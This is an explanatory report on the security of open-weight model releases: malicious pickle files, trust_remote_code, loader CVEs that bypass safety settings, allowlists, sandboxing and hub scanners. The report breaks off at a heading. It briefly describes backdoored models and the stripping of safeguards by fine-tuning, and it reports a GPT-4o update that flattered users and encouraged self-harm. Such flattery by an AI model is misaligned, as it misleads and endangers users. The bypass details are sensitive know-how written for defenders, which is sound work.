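# Securing open-weight AI models: supply-chain controls, hardened tooling, security and privacy testing, and identity checks on downloads

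## What an open model release contains and who can be harmed by it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful output. A large language model typically has billions of them, and they are most of what the developer paid for. Developers publish open-weight models on model hubs, which are websites that host models for download. The largest hub is run by the company Hugging Face. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine, fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) and share the result without asking the developer.

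An open model release raises two separate security problems. The download may harm the person who runs it, either because somebody hid malicious code or behaviour in it or because it has a flaw that nobody caught. The person who runs it may also use a sound download to harm somebody else.

### Open weights, open source and hosted models

Most of these models are not open source, though journalists and developers often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that puts few conditions on use. The developers of most public models release the weights but withhold the training code and data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licence terms and only the code needed to run them. An outsider cannot rebuild such a model from scratch (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025,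 *Beyond the Binary*). The Open Source Initiative, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, adds that where developers share neither data nor code, their design choices become the defaults for everyone downstream.

This gap makes weights harder to check for security problems than open-source software. A programmer who distrusts an open-source program can read the source, compile it and compare the result with the published copy. Weights are a very long list of numbers with no such source, so a reviewer has to run the model or probe its internals to learn what the numbers do.

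Open-weight models differ from models that people can reach only through a company's servers. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access. The most closed example is Google's Flamingo, which outsiders could not use at all. Midjourney lets people use its image generator through its own application, and Anthropic lets customers' programs send requests to Claude 4 through a programming interface (API). OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5. In all these cases, the company keeps control of the weights. Users can download the weights of Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, and a few projects, such as BLOOM, also publish their data and training code.

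A company that keeps its model's weights private can refuse customers, filter requests and answers, monitor for abuse and change the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a publisher of open weights can include a content filter with the model, but users can switch it off.

### The path of a download

Hugging Face has been the main global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By September 2026 it had passed 18 million users and 3 million models, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He also announced that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for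 $12.93 billion. NDTV reported in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* that the deal would close in the first half of 2027.

Most of those models are rarely downloaded. The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, and that about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. An attacker can therefore try to corrupt one of the few popular repositories, which presumably have more people watching them, or upload a new one among millions of obscure ones and find a way to lure people to it.

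An engineer at an insurance company who downloads a language model to summarise claims relies on its publisher, who decides what to train the model on, how to test it and what to upload. A dishonest publisher could train in a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The publisher may not be the original developer, since many models on a hub are fine-tuned or converted versions of somebody else's. Casper and colleagues argue that when a model is modified and redistributed many times, often across several countries, any participant could introduce harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to establish who did it.

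The publisher uploads the model to the hub, but the hub's operator decides what to display about the model's origin, which security checks to run on uploaded files, and which access restrictions to offer or enforce, according to *Responsibility follows control* (2026) by Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal. An intruder who broke into the hub, or into one publisher's account, could replace good files with bad ones under a name that users already trust.

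The engineer downloads a model repository, the folder that the hub serves for one model. Hugging Face documents the usual contents. A configuration file specifies how many layers the model has, how large its vocabulary is, and how its parts fit together. The weights come in one or more large files, and for a big model an index records which file holds which weights. Other files set how the model picks its next word and when it stops, how to split text into the units that the model processes, and how to format a conversation before it reaches the model (the chat template). The blogger jifengwu2k (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that a repository may also contain custom Python files, which are ordinary programs.

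Anyone who can write to the repository can alter any part of the release. They could change the weights, or leave the weights alone and change the chat template, which formats the conversation the model reads. Some weight files are also more dangerous to open than others. Older ones use pickle, Python's object-storage format, which can run code when a program opens the file. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of their layout.

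Repositories also change over time. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, they are git-based, so they keep a history of every file, and a user can request a version by branch name, tag or commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository. A user who requests a branch by name gets the latest version the publisher put there. An engineer who tested a model in March and downloads it again by branch name in June may therefore get different files.

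The next piece is the loader, the software that reads the repository and builds the running model in memory. A common one is the Transformers library, maintained by Hugging Face and outside contributors, which can fetch and build a model from its name in a line of code. The loader matters because, as jifengwu2k observes, the names attached to the weights are only conventions until some code interprets them, so the same numbers under different code are a different model. The library's maintainers control that code, and the engineer controls which version she installs and which settings she uses. A malicious file could exploit a bug in the loader even if the file's format is supposed to be safe.

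To serve the model to her colleagues, the engineer then needs an inference server, which runs the loaded model and answers requests over a network. Some of these servers download files themselves. vLLM's *repo utils* code reference includes a function that looks for a configuration file on the local disk and, if it finds none, fetches the file from Hugging Face, by default from the branch named "main". So the download that the engineer checked on her laptop may happen again, unattended, on a production machine closer to the company's data. An attacker who can reach that machine over the network may not need to tamper with the model.

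The last stage is the application, where the insurer connects the model to claims records, email or a payment system. Buytaert emphasizes this stage. A model can produce a database command, but whether the command runs depends on the permissions the product's builders gave the model. The builders also decide which actions need a person's approval and what the system logs. A backdoored model that can only write summaries may mislead the person who reads them, but it could do far more damage if it had permission to issue payments.

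The engineer and her employer control the loader, the server and the application. They depend on other people's honesty and competence for everything earlier in the supply chain, unless they can check it.

### Two directions of harm

In the first direction, the downloader is the victim. Security engineers call deliberate harm of this kind a supply-chain attack, because it reaches the victim through a component the victim chose to install. The damage may be immediate, as when opening a file runs the attacker's code, or it may come later, through the model's behaviour. The harm can also be unintentional. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including its weaknesses against hostile input. The insurer's customers may then suffer from a fault that neither they nor the insurer caused.

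In the second direction, the downloader is the attacker, and the release works roughly as its publisher intended. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The harm done by the modified text models is much less clear, because counting them gives little information about how people use them. Bengio and colleagues think that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and they worry mainly about the few who are highly motivated.

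The proposed measures divide in the same way. A model scanner inspects files for code or structures that its makers judge dangerous. Model signing attaches a cryptographic signature that shows who issued a set of files and that nobody has altered them since. Hardening closes weaknesses in the loader, the server and the hub. These measures protect downloaders who want the protection. A criminal can also check a signature to confirm that a model is genuine, and benefits from it as much as the insurer does.

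Know-your-customer (KYC) checks run the other way. Somebody verifies a person's identity, and often the person's purpose, before giving access, and the aim is to keep a sound model from a user who would misuse it. Such a check does nothing for an honest downloader whose file contains malicious code. (Checking the identity of people who *upload* models would help that downloader, but this belongs with provenance, the verifiable evidence of who produced a file and from what.)

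Testing can protect both the organisation deploying a model and other people. The insurer can protect itself by searching a model for hidden behaviour before deploying it. To protect others, a developer can fine-tune its own model on harmful material before release and see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, calls this fine-tuning test a crucial step for open releases, because testing only the unmodified model cannot show how it would behave after modification. Privacy tests, which try to extract personal data that the model absorbed in training, protect people who may never have heard of the model.

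Some harm occurs without an attacker in either position. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change. If the insurer had done this, a scanner, a signature and an identity check could all have worked correctly without preventing it. Only retesting the model after fine-tuning might have caught the change.

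### Why a release is hard to reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which had more than 3 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face when they wrote. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have apologised and released a better one, but it could not have withdrawn the copies already downloaded.

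Copies of a released model persist because everyone who downloads it has a complete copy and can share it. A hub can still delete the repository. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual misusers, though a motivated person can look for a copy stored or hosted elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute expects that halting downloads would slow a model's spread, and suggests that developers could make a harmful model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement.

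The publisher also cannot force users to update. A criminal will decline a version with stronger safeguards, and an honest company may keep running a flawed model for years because nobody there reads the publisher's notices. When a hosted model has a flaw, by contrast, the company that runs it fixes it for every customer at once.

The publisher also cannot see what people do with the model, and the nearest substitute, the download count, is a poor one. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that it measures retrievals of model-related files. An automated system that fetches the same model every night therefore adds more to the count than a person who downloads it once and runs it a million times. In Friedman's snapshot of July 2026, the most popular model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for the 3,000 models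 in his sample, which implies a total of about 2.8 billion. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion for 851,000 models over five years. Growth may explain part of the gap, but the two datasets probably also count downloads differently.

Licence terms don't reliably prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

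Permanence also benefits the insurer, which can keep an exact copy that no supplier can withdraw or quietly change, and can run it without sending claims records to another company. Bengio and colleagues allow that such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. The argument for control before release rests on more capable models. Buytaert, who favours open weights, concedes that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its publication could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would.

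### What makes a measure effective

Calling a measure effective means claiming that it stops a particular attacker, at a measurable rate, with a burden that legitimate users can bear. The claim is vague if it leaves out the attacker, the rate, or the burden.

The attacker comes first because the same measure can be strong against one attacker and useless against another. Taking down a repository may stop someone who gives up after one failed search but barely delay a well-funded group. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute says that anyone determined can remove detachable content filters, but that the filters still guard against accidents and unsophisticated misuse. The value of identity checks also depends partly on whether the person turned away can get the same model, or an equally capable one, from another website. Buytaert asks whether any ban on a release would reduce the danger or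 merely move access to another country or channel.

There are few measurements of how often these measures work. The UK AI Security Institute rated the available techniques for managing open-weight risks, but presented the ratings as its researchers' best guesses. Even a measured success rate can mislead when an attacker can try again. Suppose a check on downloaders stops 90% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. Somebody who tries ten times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and needs to succeed only once because the downloaded copy never expires. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be independent (a hub might block a person after the first refusal, or the person might learn from it), so the true figure could be lower or higher.

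The rarer malicious models are, the larger the share of a scanner's warnings that are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hub has 3 million models, of which 300 are malicious, and that its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The scanner would catch 270 malicious models and raise about 30,000 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in a hundred would be real, and users would probably learn to click past them. An identity check delays legitimate users, takes away their anonymity, and excludes people who cannot produce the right documents or an institution to vouch for them. Some of those people will be in poorer regions, and Bengio and colleagues argue that open weights are critical for those regions to take part in AI development at all.

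## How opening a model file can run code, and how safe loading prevents it

The engineer at the insurance company takes her first risk when the loader opens the weight files, before the model produces any text. With the older formats, the loader carries out whatever instructions the file's author put in it. Security researchers have publicised this danger for more than a decade, but *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the pickle format was still common. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file. Those that offered only the pickle format had more than 400 million downloads a month.

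### Why a pickle file is a program

A running Python program holds a model as an object, which bundles data with the functions that work on it. A model object contains many smaller objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Pickle can save almost any such object to a file as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a program opens the file, Python carries out these instructions in order. It keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds to the top or takes from it.

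Suppose the file holds one array of weights. An early instruction imports, by name, a function that rebuilds arrays. The next instructions put the function's inputs, such as the array's shape and numbers, on the stack. Then a "call" instruction takes the function and its inputs off the stack, runs the function and puts the finished array on the stack. Further instructions attach the array to the model. When Python reaches the stop instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

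Ordinary pickle doesn't check whether the named function has anything to do with models. It is flexible because the author of a Python class can choose which function rebuilds its objects. But if a file names Python's function for running operating-system commands, pickle will import and call that too, with inputs the file supplies. The command then runs with the same permissions as the engineer's own programs.

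The code runs before the loader returns a model, so inspecting the model afterwards is too late to stop it. The file can still produce a model that works normally. Kellas and colleagues list malicious pickle files from Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's machine, stole credentials, or opened a connection that let an attacker type commands.

### What safetensors leaves out

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a file format that stores model weights but no executable code. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of its header. The header is structured text that lists each array's name, number type, shape, and where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file contains the numbers in those arrays.

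To load an array, a program looks it up in the header and reads the bytes between the two positions listed there. If the header describes a 1,000-by-1,000 array of 16-bit numbers, the program can calculate that the array needs exactly 2 million bytes and reject the file if the positions span a different number. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker who controls every byte of the file could run code only by exploiting a bug in the program that reads it. Such a bug is possible, but the program is simple, and Kellas and colleagues note that the format has been through independent security audits.

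That guarantee is narrow. A safetensors file doesn't show who trained the weights or what behaviour they produce, so it can hold a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. The guarantee also doesn't cover the other files in the repository. The file doesn't contain the model's architecture, so the loader must get the code that uses the weights from somewhere else. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) say in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* that weights-only formats in general shift the trust problem to the source of that code.

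The code for loading a standard architecture comes from the loader library, which the engineer has already decided to trust, but the code for a new architecture may come from the model repository itself.

### Custom model code and trust_remote_code

A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to publish the code for it along with the weights, or every user would have to write it again. Hugging Face's Transformers library can download and run this code, but only if the user sets an option called trust_remote_code to true. Users are meant to read the code before they do this.

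The option requires her consent before the repository's Python files run, but it does not limit what those files can do. They run with her full permissions, as a malicious pickle file would, even if the weights are stored as safetensors.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how often models rely on such code. They searched five hubs for repositories with a custom-code tag or with files that loaders run automatically. On Hugging Face, they found 36,697 among 2,107,935 repositories, or 1.74%. The shares were 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Every model on the two smallest hubs, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, used custom code, but these hubs had only 42 repositories combined.

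So most models don't need the option, and an organisation could forbid it by default with little disruption. But the exceptions include models in high demand. One of the paper's examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose repository contained a custom configuration file in Python. Nearly two-thirds of the custom-code models on Hugging Face were text generators.

The researchers then ran four code-analysis tools on the Python files that could execute during loading. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the custom-code repositories on Hugging Face, but 78% of its findings there were "assert" statements, a minor matter of coding style. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, mostly for unsafe use of pickle and similar formats. A search for known malware patterns matched 7%, but more than four-fifths of the matches were for a 3D-graphics file format, and many others were for references to virtual machines. Overall, the study found a lot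 of careless code and little clear evidence of malice. The researchers are mainly concerned that hostile code *could* run this way, and that none of the five hubs fully isolates custom code while a model loads.

They also read about 600 developer discussions of the option. Some developers thought it only let the library read a model's metadata, and others confused it with choosing a model version. Many just wanted an error message to go away. Users like these will probably set the option to true without reading the code.

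### Configuration files and templates

A configuration file contains only text, but a loader may act on that text by fetching and running code from elsewhere. A flaw of this kind in Transformers came to light in 2026 and received a CVE number, which identifies a publicly recorded vulnerability. According to *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, one internal configuration field could name another repository on the hub, and the library would then download Python code from that repository and run it. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, from a public database of software flaws, explains that the library failed to filter out internal fields that downloaded files should not have been able to set.

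The victim only had to load the model in the ordinary way. Underhill's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (2026) quotes researchers at Pluto as saying that the library ran the code without warning, even if the victim had left trust_remote_code off. The flaw affected every version before 5.3.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a related weakness in version 5.2.0, in the code for loading a model called LightGlue, where a configuration nested inside the main one could override the user's refusal to run remote code.

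Chat templates, which format conversations, carry a similar risk. They are commonly written in Jinja, a small language with its own variables, loops and conditions, and a program has to execute a template to fill it in. If the program uses an unrestricted template engine, a hostile template may be able to reach Python's own functions, so a loader should use a restricted engine that blocks such access. A restricted engine does not stop a template from inserting hidden instructions into the conversation, which may change the model's behaviour.

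### Keras layers and a setting called "safe"

Keras is a framework for building neural networks. It saves a whole model as an archive containing a configuration file that describes the layers in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Keras rebuilds most layers from its own code, but a Lambda layer can wrap any Python function the model's author wrote, and the archive may then contain that function in executable form. The safe_mode setting, which is on by default, stops Keras from loading such functions.

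Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras's source code by hand and found several ways past its safe_mode setting. Keras barely checked whether what a configuration named as a layer was actually a layer, so a crafted file could make it import and call an unrelated Python function (CVE-2025-1550). In response, the developers restricted imports in Keras 3.9 to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then showed that an attack could be built from Keras's own modules, which included an internal function that switched safe_mode off (CVE-2025-9906), and the developers had to tighten the rules again.

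The researchers also found that Keras silently ignored safe_mode when opening files in its older HDF5 format (CVE-2025-9905). Google's security team declined to fix this and told them that it no longer regarded safe_mode as a security boundary. The Keras developers disagreed and extended the protection to the older format in version 3.11.3. The fix protects only people who update, and Keras versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most newer ones.

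Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn framework, had three comparable flaws. It lists the unfamiliar components in a file and asks users to approve each one. In two of the flaws, Skops displayed one component but used another. The third was in a feature for writing model documentation, which switched without warning to a pickle-based loader if the file was not in the expected format. The Skops developers fixed all three.

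Keras and Skops had both replaced pickle with JSON and treated the change as a security improvement, which it probably was. But JSON is only safe if the loader treats it as data. If the loader turns names in the file into function calls, the file can run code, and safety depends on how carefully the loader decides which names to accept. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker has to work with, whatever the format looks like. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can safely use JSON because its models have a fixed structure, so the file doesn't have to name any code.

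The same researchers tested whether the names of these settings affect how safe people feel. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them the survey was about security. Participants saw short loading scripts and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one. The researchers analysed the answers of the 53 participants who had loaded or shared models before.

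With safe_mode off, average comfort was 4.5, and 83% of participants worried that the model might run arbitrary code. With it on, average comfort rose to 7.8 and only 15% worried, half of them cybersecurity specialists. PyTorch, another widely used framework, has a comparable setting called weights_only, and switching it on raised comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. With weights_only off, about 53% worried about code execution, compared with 83% for safe_mode. Yet turning weights_only off is at least as dangerous, because it gives the file unrestricted use of pickle. I think the simplest explanation is that "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning and "weights_only=False" does not, though the scripts differed in other ways. The sample was also small and far from random, so the exact percentages matter less than the direction of the differences.

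### The Diffusers flaws

Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It had more than 8.1 million downloads in July 2026, according to figures cited by The Hacker News. Like Transformers, it has a `trust_remote_code` option that is meant to block custom code unless the user allows it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), published on 27 July, describes several ways a repository could run code with the option off.

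Diffusers loaded a model in two phases. In the download phase, it fetched the configuration, checked whether the repository required custom code, and stopped with an error if the user had not allowed such code. It then fetched the remaining files. In the loading phase, it read the configuration again from the local disk, determined which Python file, if any, to use for the pipeline (the code that coordinates the model's parts), and ran that file. Only the download phase checked for the user's permission, so any custom code that it missed but the loading phase found would run without that check.

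CVE-2026-44827 arose because the checking and loading phases in Diffusers used different rules to look for custom code. When the user had not asked for a custom pipeline, the loading phase converted the missing value into text and looked for a Python file with that name. The checking phase did not count such a file as custom code, so an attacker could include one in a repository and Diffusers would run it. The file could also return a working pipeline, so the victim would see nothing unusual.

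CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and everything else in another, and each request by default fetched the newest version of the repository from the hub. If somebody changed the repository between the requests, Diffusers checked a harmless configuration but loaded a malicious one. The gap between requests lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests.

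An attacker would be unlikely to hit such a short gap for a chosen victim. The researchers worried instead about popular repositories, where a brief change might catch somebody by chance. If a repository gets 10,000 fresh downloads a day, evenly spread, there is one every 8.6 seconds, so a single change would fall inside somebody's gap about 3.5% of the time. The attacker would also need permission to alter the repository, and users who already had the files on disk would be unaffected. The flaw got a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the others, and NixOS's *CVE-2026-45804* entry lists the attack's complexity as high.

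CVE-2026-44513 covers three cases reported by a GitHub user called Vancir and described in OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). In the first, a user loads a model from one repository and its pipeline code from another, and the check searches the wrong repository's list of files. In the second, the user loads a model from disk with pipeline code from the hub, so Diffusers skips the download phase, which includes the check. In the third, the model folder on disk contains custom code, which Diffusers runs unchecked for the same reason. The third case matters for companies that download a model once, copy it to an internal server and assume that loading it from there is safer.

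Zaban and Shani describe all of these as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, the standard term for a program that checks something and uses it later, when it may have changed. Strictly, only CVE-2026-45804 depends on a change between the check and the use. In the other cases the files stayed the same, and the check either covered the wrong place or never ran. Requesting one exact commit of a repository should prevent the attack on CVE-2026-45804, because both requests then return the same version. It would not have helped against CVE-2026-44827, because the hostile file could be in that same commit.

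Diffusers 0.38.0 fixed the common cause by moving the check from the download phase into the function that every piece of custom code must pass through just before it runs. If the user has not allowed custom code, loading now stops with an error, regardless of how the code arrived.

Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws on 19 March 2026. They date the fixed version to 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives 1 May. Anyone who updated by the end of May was safe from these flaws well before the July publication. For people who could not update at once, the maintainers suggested using only audited sources and searching local model folders for unexpected Python files, but according to OSV, only the update fixes the problem.

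Zaban and Shani also reported a related weakness in Transformers, which affects users who have *agreed* to run a repository's code. On some loading paths, the library fetches the newest version of the code file, even if the configuration came from an earlier version. An author could publish harmless code, wait for people to review and trust it, and then briefly replace it with harmful code. Transformers prints a warning when this happens but runs the code anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Users can protect themselves by pinning the code to the exact version they reviewed.

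### Allowlists for pickle files

Because pickle will remain in use for some time, some defences try to make pickle files safer to open. Model scanners mostly use a blocklist of functions known to be dangerous, but Python has many functions, and a blocklist misses any dangerous one that nobody thought to include. An allowlist instead refuses every function except a short list of permitted ones.

PyTorch's weights-only loading reads the pickle instructions as usual, but stops with an error if one of them would import anything outside an allowlist, a short list of functions for rebuilding arrays and simple values. PyTorch introduced this in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6.

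Weights-only loading blocks some harmless models because its list of allowed functions is too short. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed a function that weights-only loading forbids. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Users can add functions to the list, but they must judge for themselves which are safe. Some libraries turn the protection off in their own code. Flair, a language-processing library, does this so that its models will load, and its users may never know.

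PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, creates a separate allowlist for each library. It starts from the source code of the class that the library is supposed to load and finds the types of object that class contains, then the types inside those, and so on. It also records the functions that rebuild objects of these types. From this it produces a list of what a pickle file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. A replacement for Python's pickle module enforces both lists. If a file imports something that is not on the list, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets a model load even if its file mentions a leftover training setting that the program never uses.

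The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and on 252 apparently benign models from 16 libraries. It blocked all 84 and loaded 201 of the benign models correctly, or 79.8%. Weights-only loading also blocked all 84, but loaded only 157, or 62.3%. The difference comes from a few libraries:

| Library | Benign models | Loaded by weights-only | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
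| PyAnnote | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

For most libraries, PickleBall offered no advantage, and for MeloTTS it did slightly worse. It was most useful for Flair and PyAnnote. The two YOLO libraries, which recognise objects in images, account for 44 of its 51 failures, mainly because their files refer to the same code under inconsistent names, a problem that looks fixable. The overall percentages depend heavily on which libraries the researchers sampled, so for a company that uses only one of them, that library's row is more useful.

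The perfect score against malicious files also deserves some caution. Even if the 84 files were a random sample of all attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5%. The sample wasn't random, since scanners had found 82 of the files on Hugging Face and the researchers built the other two to get past scanners. None came from an attacker trying to defeat an allowlist, who would try to combine permitted functions into something harmful, as Digregorio and colleagues did with Keras's trusted modules. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on PickleBall but don't rule one out. PickleBall's lists also leave some room for such an attack, since they allowed 61 to 64 functions to be called, while the benign models used between 2 and 11.

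PickleBall also required small manual edits to some libraries before it could analyse them. Building a list then took a median of 14 seconds, and enforcing it added a median of 1.75% to loading time. That increase was measured against the version of pickle written in Python. Most people use a faster version written in C, so their slowdown would probably be larger.

### Converting files to a safer format

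A simpler option is to stop using pickle. Once somebody has extracted the arrays from a pickle file and saved them as safetensors, nobody else needs to open the original. Opening the original can run malicious code, so whoever converts it should use a restricted loader or a machine with nothing on it worth stealing. Conversion preserves only the arrays, so somebody has to separately supply any custom Python objects the model depends on.

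Publishers often keep the pickle file after converting it to safetensors. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month, and the safetensors copy does not protect a program that loads the pickle file. They also found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 whose publishers had added a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had released the weights as safetensors.

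Estimates of how far safetensors has spread differ widely. Siddiq and colleagues write that only 6.6% of models have adopted it, and say that another research group's analysis confirms this. But the figure appears in their discussion of earlier research, none of their results tables supports it, and they don't define what it counts. It might be a share of all Hugging Face repositories, including those with no weights, or of some smaller group. It is also unclear whether a repository with both formats counts as having adopted safetensors. Repositories that offer both get 1.70 billion downloads a month, so the figure can't be a share of downloads. I would not use it to estimate how many models in use have a safetensors version.

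### Loading in isolation

The defences described so far are meant to stop hostile code from running. Sandboxed loading limits the damage if some runs anyway. The insurer could open new models on a virtual machine with no network connection, no stored passwords and no access to claims records. If a malicious file ran code there, the code would have no sensitive data to steal and no way to send it out. Unlike an allowlist, this works even against a flaw that nobody has discovered yet.

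A model loaded in a sandbox eventually has to leave it or do its job inside it. If the engineer saves the loaded model as a new pickle file and copies it to a production server, she may copy the attack too. It is safer to export only the arrays, as safetensors, and combine them with architecture code from a library she trusts. A model that needs its own custom code can't be moved this way, so it has to run in the sandbox permanently. The insurer must then let claims records in and summaries out, which restores some of the access the sandbox was meant to block.

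Hubs leave most of the work of safe loading to their users. Digregorio and colleagues note that Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models, relies on the isolation of its online notebooks. This protects people who run a model there, but not those who download it. Hugging Face scans uploaded files, and 39 of the 53 survey participants said such scanning by a hub would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

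## How hubs scan models and what the scanners miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files to catch hostile ones before anyone loads them. The scanners find malicious models, but they miss some kinds of attack entirely and raise so many false alarms that a warning label is weak evidence that a file is dangerous.

### From upload to warning label

Hugging Face runs several scanners on each uploaded file and shows the results beside it. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists five. Two look for ordinary malware: ClamAV compares files with signatures of known malicious programs, and VirusTotal, which Hugging Face announced it was adding in October 2025, collects verdicts from dozens of antivirus engines. The other three specialise in models. PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and flags those classed as dangerous. Guardian, from the security company Protect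 AI, and a scanner from the software company JFrog use rules to detect suspicious structures in model files, such as Keras layers that contain code. Both are proprietary, but Protect AI also publishes an open-source scanner, ModelScan, which researchers often test instead.

A flag does not block the download. The user has to decide whether to trust the file (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026, *SafePickle*). PickleScan's report lists the imports it found, which someone who knows Python can check, but the other scanners show only a verdict. If the engineer at the insurance company downloads models with a script, she may never open the web page that shows the scan results.

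In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected the 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models, which used a general-purpose Python function that attackers also find useful.

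Every "unsafe" label in that sample was a false alarm, and about a third of the labelled files were marked "caution". The other 685 pickle files had no valid scan result. The researchers found no malicious code in those either, but a user could easily mistake a missing result for a clean one.

Other hubs do less scanning. Pradhan and colleagues also uploaded malicious test models to OpenCSG, ModelScope and GitHub. OpenCSG has a scanner, but it never scanned their repository. ModelScope and GitHub had no scanner for model files.

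### Three kinds of scanner

Static scanners read a file without running it. For a pickle file, most of them list the functions it would import and compare the names with a blocklist, an allowlist or both. ModelScan relies mainly on a blocklist, Fickling (an open-source tool from the security firm Trail of Bits) relies on an allowlist, and PickleScan uses both.

Blocklists tend to lag behind attackers. After the disclosure of the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI. Weeks later, other scanners on the hub still missed files that exploited the flaw, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026). Allowlists instead flag many harmless functions.

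Both kinds of list classify functions by name. The function in the YOLO files fetches a named part of an object. A model can use it to rebuild a layer, and an attacker can use it to access something dangerous, but the import looks the same in both cases. Changing the list can't separate these uses, because they differ in what the file does with the function after importing it.

Dynamic scanners load the model on an isolated machine and record what it does, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. They can detect malicious instructions however the attacker encoded them, as long as the instructions have a visible effect. But the scanner observes only one run, on one machine, with whatever software that machine has. Digregorio and colleagues had to leave three malicious files out of a test because they targeted Windows and the test machines ran Linux. Dynamic scanning also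 takes more computing power, and the scanner must be protected from the code it runs.

Learned classifiers use statistics instead of a list. Their developers train a model on files they have labelled malicious or harmless. The classifier may recognise an attack that nobody has written a rule for. It may also wrongly flag harmless files that are unlike those in its training set, and it usually cannot show a reviewer which part of a file is the problem.

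### Attacks that scanners miss

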